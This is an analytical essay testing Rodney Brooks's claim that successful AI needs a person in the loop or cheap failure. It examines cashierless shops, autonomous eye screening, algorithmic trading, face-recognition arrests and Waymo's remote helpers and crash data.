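# Rodney Brooks's claim that successful AI needs a human in the loop or cheap failure

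## What Brooks claimed in 2021, and how he has restated it

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and directed its artificial intelligence laboratory from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. According to his biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he is now chief technology officer of Robust AI, a maker of warehouse robots that he also co-founded. At the end of September 2021, he published a short article, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, on the website of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Brooks (2021) argued that just about every successful deployment of AI either has "a person somewhere in the loop" or does very little harm when it blunders. The magazine printed the article in its October issue under the title "A Human in the Loop".

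That claim is the deployment rule. Another claim, the intelligence forecast, appeared under the online headline: "AI won't surpass human intelligence anytime soon." Brooks did not argue for the forecast in the body of the article, but he has held something like it for years. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he wrote that in surveys about when AI will reach human level, he usually expects it to take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. He has also put dates on some milestones. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still expected no AI system with a mouse's kind of continuing existence before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and no robot with any real idea of its own existence before 2050. These milestones have little to do with skill at a particular task, so a run of superhuman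 results in mathematics would count against the forecast as the magazine worded it, but not against any of the three milestones.

Either the rule or the forecast could be true without the other. A Roomba runs unattended with hardly any intelligence because its mistakes do little harm. A system more intelligent than any person might still need someone to check its work if a mistake could kill someone.

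### The rule and its examples

A person in the loop is someone who directs, checks or corrects an AI system's output before or while it takes effect, though people disagree about how broadly the phrase applies. The cost of failure is the harm done when the system makes a mistake that nobody catches. In 2021, Brooks did not define either term or say what makes a deployment successful.

Brooks's rule describes only successful systems, so it doesn't imply that adding a person will make a product work. Because he wrote "just about every", a single exception wouldn't refute it. A critic would need a fair number of successful systems that run with nobody directing or checking them, in places where an uncaught mistake does serious harm. The rule also specifies a person, so a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, doesn't meet that condition even though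 it checks the work.

Brooks took his first two examples from iRobot. The Roomba is his example of cheap failure, because at worst it leaves a dustball on the floor. The company's bomb-disposal robots are his example of a person in the loop. A mistake there could kill someone, so a human always gave the robot its commands. In *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 Newsweek interview, Brooks said 6,500 of iRobot's machines had gone to war zones.

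Like the Roomba, online advertising software runs without human review, and a silly choice of advertisement does no significant damage. Search engines and dating sites are less clear-cut. Both offer a list, and the user skips the bad results or declines to meet the unsuitable stranger. Brooks's point was that the user makes the final choice, which puts a person in the loop. But that choice also limits the harm a bad result can do. A search engine that acted on its own top result without anyone checking could do a lot of harm. The two halves of the rule are therefore less separate than the "or" between them suggests, because failure often does little harm only when a person is there to catch it.

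In 2021, Brooks used the driver of a car as his example of a person in the loop whose presence is a matter of life and death. He was writing about Level 2 driving automation, in which the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to take over. Robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are meant to operate at Level 4, which requires no human takeover within set areas and conditions.

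His last example was the smart speaker. A mistake there does little harm, since the worst outcome is usually the wrong song, but Brooks still counted the users as people in the loop because they learn which phrasings the device can handle and adapt their speech to it. They correct the machine mostly by doing some of its work, so they are in the loop in a much looser sense than a soldier commanding a robot.

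Brooks also gave two cases in which AI had failed badly. Some drivers of Level 2 cars stopped paying attention, and people died. Police arrested innocent people after face-recognition software misidentified them. He offered both as failures with no person in the loop, though it is open to question whether the arrests really lacked a human check. The cars each had a driver whose job was to supervise, so the rule works only if "in the loop" means actually watching, which is much harder for a company to ensure than having someone in the seat.

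### The laws of 2024

Brooks returned to the subject in May 2024, in the closing keynote of a conference at MIT for heads of corporate technology. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) reported on his blog that the talk ended with three "laws" of artificial intelligence. That July, Brooks (2024) published them with a short commentary in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. According to one law, people who see an AI system perform a task immediately overestimate its competence at related tasks. The other two overlap with his 2021 article.

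In 2024 Brooks wrote, "Most successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop", adding that this may be the person the system is helping, and that human intelligence "smooths the edges". This version is looser than the 2021 one because "just about every" has become "most", which allows many more exceptions. It is also stricter, because it omits cheap failure as an alternative to having a human in the loop. An advertising system that nobody supervises fit the 2021 claim but is an exception to the 2024 one, unless the reader who ignores the advertisement counts as a person in the loop.

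Brooks also changed how he used the Roomba. In 2021 it was his example of a machine that could run alone because its errors did not matter. By 2024 he was using it to illustrate the human in the loop, because the owner can pick it up by its handle and move it when it gets stuck. The machine had not changed in any relevant way. Both descriptions are true, but if rescuing a stuck appliance is enough, almost any product with an owner has a person in the loop, and the law becomes very hard to refute.

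Brooks replaced cheap failure with a different safeguard, which he calls boxing in. It means restricting where an AI system is used and what it may do. Under his remaining law, a system that isn't boxed in keeps running into a long tail of odd cases, each rare but together common enough to matter, and engineers need decades to find and fix them. Brooks contrasted chess with driving. Chess is a closed world where no unexpected pieces appear, and computers eventually mastered it by brute force. Driving takes place in an open world, and his list of what may turn up on the road includes blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers cope by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving, but a system without such abilities needs training for each oddity.

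The published law also says that the fixes for these special cases are themselves "AI-complete", a sentence missing from Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the talk. A reply under the post explains that this means, roughly, that repairing the fault would require a complete AI system more powerful than the one the repair would produce. If that is right, patching will never cover every special case, and the practical choice is to keep the system away from most of them.

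Boxing a system in, as a fence does for a warehouse robot, reduces the number of strange situations it meets, while cheap failure limits the damage when it meets one. Brooks has since emphasized boxing in more and more. In January 2026 he applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), models trained to predict text that underlie chatbots and coding assistants. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that more training does not necessarily improve them, but "Boxing things in does." Boxing in an agent, an LLM that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools, is harder because every added tool increases what a mistake can affect.

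### Users and hidden staff

Brooks's 2024 commentary also sorted people in the loop into two kinds. The first are users, who carry some of the responsibility for what the system does and correct for its faults, often without noticing, as when someone picks the useful link from a page of search results. The second are staff whose part in the work the company deliberately hides, a strategy Brooks described as "fake it until you make it". He gave as examples San Francisco's driverless cars, with their remote helpers, and the delivery robots on university campuses. For cars, this help is usually called remote assistance, which means that staff elsewhere answer a driverless car's requests for guidance without steering it.

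The distinction matters for any test of the rule, because an outsider who does not know that a product relies on hidden staff will take it for a counterexample. Users' corrections are plain to see and, unlike staff, cost the company nothing.

In his most striking example, Brooks wrote that "a major online seller" had recently shut down supermarkets where customers could pick up their shopping, leave, and be charged automatically. He said people in India had spent an hour or more on each customer, watching and rewatching video to work out what had gone into the basket. He gave no source for the figure.

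The description fits Amazon's Just Walk Out system. Amazon (2024) explained that cameras and sensors detect a shopper's hand at the shelf, software adds the item to a virtual cart, and the shopper leaves without passing a till. In April 2024 the company said it was removing the system from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. Del Rey (2024) discussed the decision with Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. The shops stayed open at that point, and Amazon was giving their customers "smart" shopping carts instead.

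Press reports claimed that more than 1,000 people in India watched and labelled the videos, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*. According to another report, people were involved in 700 of every 1,000 shopping sessions in 2022. Amazon denied that the system relied on reviewers watching remotely. The company wrote that its staff labelled shopping data to improve the software and did not watch live video to produce receipts. In a statement that Tabla, a Singapore news outlet, took from Business Insider, a spokesperson added that staff "may also validate a small minority of shopping visits" in which the software could not determine with confidence what a customer had bought.

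Kumar gave the fullest account. The software assigns a confidence level to each judgement about who took what. If the level is too low, a person may check the purchase before the receipt goes out. Staff also review a sample of cases close to the threshold, because the system "can't audit itself". Kumar told Del Rey that people reviewed only a small portion of receipts, but he would not say how small. He thought the figure of 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He said workers had tagged a large share of the early sessions in the big shops, but they did so afterwards, to train the software.

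A person who checks a doubtful basket before the customer is charged is in the loop, but one who labels last week's video to train next month's model is not, because the customer has already paid. So on Amazon's own evidence, Brooks was right that the shops had hidden staff in the loop, and the dispute is over how many receipts they reviewed. The press figure cannot support his claim of an hour per customer, because it is a count of sessions, not hours.

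It is also doubtful that the staff caused the system to fail in the large shops. Kumar explained that people on a big grocery trip want to see a running total and their coupons applied. He agreed that the carts cost less, because their cost rises with the number of shoppers while that of Just Walk Out rises with floor area, and he did not mention reviewers' wages. Just Walk Out did better in small shops. It ran in about 140 locations belonging to other businesses in April 2024, and in over 360 in January 2026, when Amazon announced that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops. Fortune (2026) treated the sale of the technology to others as the success that came out of the failed shops. A stadium kiosk sells few products, its customers buy two or three of them, and a wrong receipt costs somebody a few dollars. The part of the business that survived is boxed in and fails cheaply, which fits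 the 2021 rule better than the law that Brooks used the shops to illustrate.

In 2025 Brooks extended his claim from a description of past successes to a prediction. He argued in the Newsweek interview that AI systems that act in the real world will need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, because nothing grounds them in reality. His yearly review of his own forecasts has a category, "hemming and hawing", for products that seem to work unaided but depend on what he called "humans in the loop that the companies never disclose". The category lets him score a forecast as correct when a product has arrived without the promised autonomy.

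In July 2026 Brooks wrote that food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. Only the operator is in the loop in any useful sense, since a human courier would also need the loader and the customer. In the same post Brooks presented Robust AI's machines as the honest alternative. He wrote that they have no remote operators, but anyone in the warehouse can grab one by its body or handlebar and redirect it. Like a Roomba's owner, these people can step in but mostly don't have to, unlike the soldier who gave a bomb-disposal robot its commands.

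## Why the rule might hold, and the main objections to it

Brooks bases his case for the rule on a contrast between chess and driving. In his 2024 post, he followed computer chess from 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined how a program might play, to the 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In that time, programmers never had to deal with odd positions one at a time, because the same search handled both common and rare positions.

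If Brooks is right, driving offers no such shortcut, and its long tail of rare events would be hard to reduce. Suppose, for illustration, that a million kinds of odd event, all equally rare, together affect 1% of a car's trips. Training the system to handle one kind would help on only one trip in 100 million, so engineers would have to do this for half a million kinds to halve the number of affected trips.

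Brooks's argument depends on the system needing separate training for each oddity because it lacks a human driver's general abilities. But if learning about plastic bags also helps a system deal with sheets of styrofoam, the tail of rare cases shrinks much faster than in the example, and his estimate of decades may be too pessimistic. Engineers can measure how much such learning carries over, and the results for today's systems may differ from those in 2021.

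Brooks also suggested why people keep expecting machines to manage alone. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) argued that people mistake a machine's performance, meaning success at a particular task, for competence, the wider ability we would expect of a person who succeeded at it. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer either question.

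The example is out of date, since chatbots that accept pictures now answer such questions easily. Even so, a machine that performs well can fail where a person wouldn't. In Flagship Pioneering's 2019 conversation *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, Brooks described vision software, of the kind used in self-driving cars, that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A company that judges its system by a good demonstration may therefore remove the person from the loop too early.

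### The rule as a calculation

Brooks gave no formula, but a simple one makes the rule easier to test. Let b be what a task is worth to whoever runs the system, p the probability that the system gets it wrong, and c the cost of an error that nobody catches. Without a reviewer, the system pays for itself if

pc < b

Now add a reviewer, who costs h per task and catches a share r of the errors. Fewer errors get through, but the company has to pay for the reviewer's time, so the condition becomes

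p(1 − r)c + h < b

The reviewer is worth having only if h is less than prc, which is the loss that the reviewer prevents.

Suppose a firm uses software to pay its invoices and saves $5 of clerical work on each. The software gets 2% of them wrong, and a wrong payment costs $1,000 on average. Errors cost $20 per invoice, four times what the software saves. If a clerk spends $2 worth of time checking each invoice and catches 90% of the errors, the checking and the remaining errors together cost $4 per invoice, $1 less than the software saves. The table compares this case with two others.

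| Case | p | c | Cost per invoice without the clerk | Cost per invoice with the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $4 |
| Errors do less harm | 2% | $100 | $2 | $2.20 |
| Errors are rarer | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 | $2.20 |

Brooks names two ways to make the software profitable: employ the clerk, or use the software only where mistakes are cheap. He omits a third, which is to reduce the error rate. At 0.2%, the firm does slightly better without the clerk, even though each wrong payment still costs $1,000.

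The rule leaves out the probability of error, which makes sense if the long tail of unusual cases keeps that probability high wherever mistakes are serious. The rule therefore depends on a claim about error rates, which can change.

The formula also doesn't specify who bears each cost. For a search engine, h is zero because the users do the reviewing, and Brooks noted in 2017 that the best answer only has to be among the top five or so. Someone other than the maker or user can also bear the cost of an error. A wrongful arrest, for example, may cost the software's maker nothing, so the maker can profit from selling the software even if it does more harm than good.

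### Who counts as being in the loop

Counting a Roomba's owner as a person in the loop already makes the rule hard to refute, and Brooks has since counted more kinds of people. In July 2026 he named three groups who intervene with the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company: customer agents, remote advisers, and gig workers who come to shut a door that somebody left open. In a January 2026 column carried by ArcaMax, he described these gig workers "scampering around the city" as part of the human help that the cars need. They matter to the service, but someone who closes a door is correcting a passenger's mistake rather than a software error.

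On his company's website, a summary of his Newsweek interview goes further and gives as one of his themes that humans "will always be in the loop and must retain agency over machines". The second part of this claim is about what ought to happen, so no evidence about products could count against it.

The best reply is to count someone as in the loop only if removing them would let more of the system's own errors take effect. By this test, a soldier commanding a bomb-disposal robot is clearly in the loop, but a customer who lifts a meal out of a delivery robot is not. The test makes the rule refutable, because a critic can look for successful systems whose errors have serious consequences and whose error rate would hardly change if the people around them left.

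### Eye screening and automated trading

At least two candidates were in use before Brooks wrote the article. One is IDx-DR, software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery, with four hours of training, photograph each eye twice. One algorithm checks the quality of the pictures and another looks for signs such as small haemorrhages, so no clinician has to interpret the pictures. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor receives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or screen again in 12 months.

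Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Abràmoff had founded the company that made it, but the researchers compared its results with those of expert readers at an outside centre. Of the 819 people they could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of these cases and missed 25. It also raised a false alarm for 65 of the other 621 people.

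An eye specialist is supposed to examine everyone the software refers, and so can correct a false alarm before treatment begins. Nobody examines the patients the software clears, including the 25 with disease. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, estimated that specialists may never see 85 to 90% of the people screened.

A defender of the rule could reply that a miss does little harm, because the patient comes back in a year. The trial partly supports this. The software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so nearly everyone it missed had a milder form. When the researchers also used a more detailed retinal scan to identify these patients, the software caught 47 of 51. But the other four could lose their sight, and a year is a long time for them to wait. The software is acceptable mainly because it rarely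 makes its worst mistakes, a condition that Brooks's rule leaves out.

A human check might not have caught more cases either. Abràmoff and colleagues cited earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, compared with 87% for the software.

The maker has also limited the system to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision. If the software can't produce a result, staff must test the patient again or refer them. According to the label, physicians should review the results, but a family doctor who can't read a retina can do little more than pass them on.

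The product's success is less certain. Hanhart and colleagues cited the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, and noted that the maker accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, which few AI companies do. They also reported that 12% to 43% of images are unusable when staff don't dilate the pupil.

Autonomous screening can help a lot when the alternative is no examination. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a randomized trial among young people with diabetes. All of those offered autonomous screening at their diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who got an ordinary referral. But only 64% of those with an abnormal result went on to see an eye care provider, so the human check on referrals is also incomplete.

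*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) points out a less visible drawback of removing the clinician, which is that such systems lose the continual feedback a clinician would provide. If Brooks is right about the long tail, engineers would find the rare cases through that feedback. Still, for the patients it clears, the software works without a person in the loop on a task where a mistake can be serious. That makes it an exception to the 2021 rule, though it closely fits his later advice about boxing in.

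Automated trading is an older and much larger case. Algorithms accounted for nearly 80% of trading volume in foreign exchange futures and 62% in equity futures from October 2012 to October 2014, according to a US regulator's figures cited in Raconteur's *The rise of AI and algorithms in the financial services sector*. Not all trading algorithms use AI, but the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, investigated a sample of high-frequency firms in 2022 and found several using machine learning on a large scale in algorithms that make trading decisions themselves. Its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, adds that the models mostly predicted prices and that the algorithms could take only a limited range of actions.

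Software reviews most of these orders, and people review the exceptions. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to run automated risk checks before an order reaches the market, according to the legal news site JD Supra. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it.

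They also watch the system as a whole. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, describes limits on price, order size and total position that operate independently of the AI. Human traders supervise and can intervene, so FMSB doesn't regard the systems as fully autonomous.

Failure is cheap only while those limits work. On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The SEC (2013) put the loss at more than $460 million and found that Knight had lacked adequate controls immediately before orders went to the market. The router was ordinary software, but an AI model with the same access could do the same damage.

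Trading is a weaker counterexample than eye screening because traders still supervise it. Nobody checks most orders, but some errors would run for longer without that supervision. Trading does expose a gap in the rule, since an automatic limit can do much of what Brooks assigns to a person, and faster than any person could.

### When the reviewer misses the error

Knight Capital had people who could have caught the fault. The SEC found that an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened that morning, and the firm didn't act on them. This may be because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

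The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. But people are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited evidence that attention fades within about half an hour. Operators who no longer run the process by hand also lose the skill they need to take over.

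In the formula's terms, r depends on p. At an error rate of 2%, the clerk who checks invoices sees about one mistake in every 50 invoices. At 0.2%, it is one in 500, and the clerk will probably miss a larger share of them. So a system can become accurate enough to make its reviewer less attentive before it is accurate enough to work without one.

Experiments have measured r. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%. In the invoice example, the clerk must catch more than 85% of errors for the software to save money. At 45%, the cost per invoice is $13.

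A reviewer can also overrule a correct answer, which the formula doesn't account for. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance where the AI was the better of the two and to help where the person was. Reviewers may therefore be least useful where the AI is strongest.

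Companies and governments may keep a human reviewer anyway, to have someone to blame. Hanhart and colleagues use the term "liability sinks" for professionals who are held responsible for AI decisions they have little control over.

Brooks presented the wrongful arrests as failures with nobody in the loop. The case of Robert Williams, which Kashmir Hill reported for the New York Times in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), doesn't fit that description. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A Michigan State Police examiner had run a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which matched it to Williams's driving licence photo. The examiner's report warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security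 contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

Several people handled the match before the arrest, but their review failed because it added no new evidence. The contractor compared the photo with the same video the software used, and so was likely to make the same mistake. Checking where Williams had been that day could have caught the error.

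Brooks can accept most of this, since his rule covers only successful systems. But he can't explain every failure by saying that nobody was really in the loop, because then only the successes would count as having a reviewer, and the rule would be true by definition. To avoid that, a company would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and do so before anyone knows whether the product has succeeded.

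### From the rule to the forecast

Supporters of Brooks often treat his two claims as one. NAB Amplify's trade article *No Robot Overlords Just Yet* endorsed the rule, and its full headline includes the claim that AI will still require humans. Hiltzik (2026) praised Brooks in the Los Angeles Times column *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* for debunking exaggerated predictions about self-driving cars, humanlike robots and chatbots.

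But the forecast doesn't follow from the rule. Greater intelligence helps mainly by lowering p, the chance of an error, and if c, the cost of each error, is high enough, even a tiny p makes errors too expensive. Suppose a system makes one error per million tasks, each error costs $10 million, and each task is worth $5. Errors cost $10 per task on average, so the system still needs a reviewer or some limit on the damage. Regulation can also keep people in the loop however good the system is, as European rules on algorithmic trading do.

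The best argument for connecting the two claims is the long tail of unusual cases. If machines need people because they lack general abilities, then the continuing need for people is a sign that human-level intelligence is still some way off. This is reasonable evidence where people stay because machines make errors, but much weaker where they stay because of the law, liability or customers' preferences. In either case, it is evidence only about the systems that existed at the time.

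Brooks's other reasons for the forecast have little to do with the rule. In the Flagship Pioneering conversation, he argued that AI doesn't keep improving by itself, because each advance needs new ideas that come along "every few decades". He also wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, citing Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening adoption cycles, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. His examples are fair evidence about adoption, but a technology can spread slowly while its abilities grow quickly.

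Some of Brooks's claims about what AI can do no longer hold. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Coding agents passed that level long ago, but someone may still have to check the code they write.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate these questions more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, which they expect to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Like Brooks, they expect people to stay in control, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. But they count reviewing individual decisions as only one form of control, alongside auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system, and limits on what it can access. On that view, a company can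 stop having a person check each output and still keep the system under human control.

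## Robotaxis and their remote helpers

When Brooks published his rule in 2021, he could say that all production cars were at Level 2, which makes the driver responsible for catching every mistake. Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its cars drove only about 328,000 miles without a driver in 2021. By February 2026 they were driving more than four million miles a week. Robotaxis are a severe test of the rule because a driving error can kill someone and nobody sits at the wheel to prevent it.

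### Brooks's verdicts on Cruise and Waymo

In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He predicted that a service that could stop anywhere would arrive in 2032 at the earliest. Cruise, a General Motors company, seemed to offer the more limited kind of service in San Francisco in 2023. Brooks did not count it, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS," he wrote in January 2024, and he assumed the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise. Cruise had stopped driverless operations by then, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

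In January 2025 Brooks agreed that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted would not arrive before 2032. He still didn't count his forecast as wrong because, he said, the service had "humans in the loop." As a regular passenger, he also complained that the service sets his pickup point and that the car often doesn't stop at his house.

Brooks has since changed his standard. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he decided that services with remote helpers could count towards the 50, and predicted that Waymo would still fall short. If the same services counted towards his 2032 forecast, Waymo would have beaten it by years, leaving aside his complaint about where the cars stop.

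Waymo is also expanding faster than he expected. He thought it would reach ten cities in 2026, but in November Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, put the number at 15. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave the company's figure of 13 operating areas. Waymo remains unlikely to reach 50 cities in 2027, since it would have to more than triple its total from 15.

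Brooks thinks that how often people intervene will determine whether robotaxis make money. In January 2026 he wrote that this was "believed to be every few miles of driving", without saying who believed it. He granted that remote help differs from a driver grabbing the wheel, but argued that cars that need it still fall short of what Level 4 promises.

In July, Brooks contrasted Waymo's crews with Robust AI's robots, which he wrote "just work", but much of the difference comes from the setting. The warehouse's own workers redirect the robots, so Robust AI doesn't need to employ anyone to do it. Waymo has to pay for that help because, as Brooks pointed out, bystanders have no way to communicate with its cars. In November 2025, an empty Waymo had tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house, where a pallet was sticking out. Brooks resorted to walking straight at the car until it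 backed up, and had to do so three times. He inferred that a remote helper eventually turned it around.

### What the helpers do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the helpers' job much more narrowly: staff do not watch any car continuously, and the driving software can reject their advice.

Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies about such staff that February. Most described a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

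According to Waymo's reply to Markey, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, a car may send staff a request to check whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, or for help getting around an obstacle. It sometimes does this even when it could confidently proceed. Staff usually answer in a few seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and making its own decisions, and the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. Staff also have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

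"Intervention rate" could mean how often cars ask for help, how often people answer, or how often an answer changes what the car does. Senator Edward J. Markey asked for the first and third figures, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets but said requests per mile had fallen. Without the figures, outsiders can't check that trend or Brooks's claim of "every few miles".

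### How much driving the staff can attend to

Waymo's staffing figures do set a limit. In February 2026 it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time, about 3,000 cars, and more than four million miles of driving a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so the helpers worked about

70 × 168 = 11,760 hours

Waymo did not give an average speed. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, the cars drove for about

4,000,000 ÷ 15 = 267,000 hours

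If each helper attends to one car at a time, helpers can cover at most about 4% of the driving, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to attend to all of it. The limit is 3% if the cars average 10 miles an hour and 7% if they average 25. The true share must be lower, because helpers also spend time waiting for requests, checking cabins and dealing with the aftermath of collisions.

This rules out someone in an office secretly driving each car, but the cars could still be getting frequent help. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves up to 106 seconds of staff time per ride. If cars requested help every three miles, staff would still have about 30 seconds for each request, so Brooks's estimate is possible. The share of time doesn't clearly separate Waymo from Cruise either, since 4% is also "a few percent".

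The limit is more useful for judging cost. On these assumptions, about 1,600 cars were moving at any moment, or roughly 23 for each helper, while the same number of ordinary taxis would have needed about 1,600 drivers. Waymo also pays people to clean, charge and recover its cars, so this doesn't prove that it makes a profit. But the cost of remote assistance alone seems unlikely to erase the saving from removing drivers.

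### The crash record

If people attend to so little of the driving, safety depends heavily on the software. The best outside evidence on how safe it is comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty was that federal rules made robotaxi companies report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which made the test harder for the robotaxis. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

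Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower. The gap varied between cities:

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
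| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, too few to support a conclusion. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly within the city, but the figure for human drivers also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. Dense city streets probably produce more crashes per mile, so that comparison may be unfair to Waymo. The Phoenix comparison may instead favor Waymo, because Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

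Crashes that injured someone were 81% rarer for Waymos than for human drivers, but about half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people were in them to be hurt. The absence of deaths doesn't prove much either, because at the human rate 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, and Waymo could have had none by luck alone. The human drivers also included drunk and distracted ones, so the study doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

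Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo for its mileage and on their own judgement of which crashes people would report. They left out freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is a fair reading, and the gap between the cars and human drivers is too large for any one of these problems to account for easily.

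### Avoiding collisions and finishing trips

At 30 miles an hour a car travels 44 feet a second, so if a remote helper takes five seconds to answer, the car has gone 220 feet. A helper can't stop the car from hitting a child who runs into the road, and Waymo acknowledged in its letter to Markey that the requests for help "aren't designed" for avoiding collisions in real time.

Avoiding sudden collisions therefore seems to meet neither condition of Brooks's rule, because nobody checks the software's decision before it takes effect and a mistake can kill. As with the eye-screening software, the service is acceptable because its error rate is low.

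Brooks could reply that a helper who sends a car around a blocked lane may prevent a crash that would have happened a minute later. The IIHS figures describe cars with such help available, so they don't measure how safe the software would be alone. Waymo has also kept its cars mostly on slower roads, where crashes do less damage. Nearly half of its 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, and none where it was above 45. Above all, the rule covers only successful deployments, and in January 2026 Brooks gave Waymo only "a shot at succeeding".

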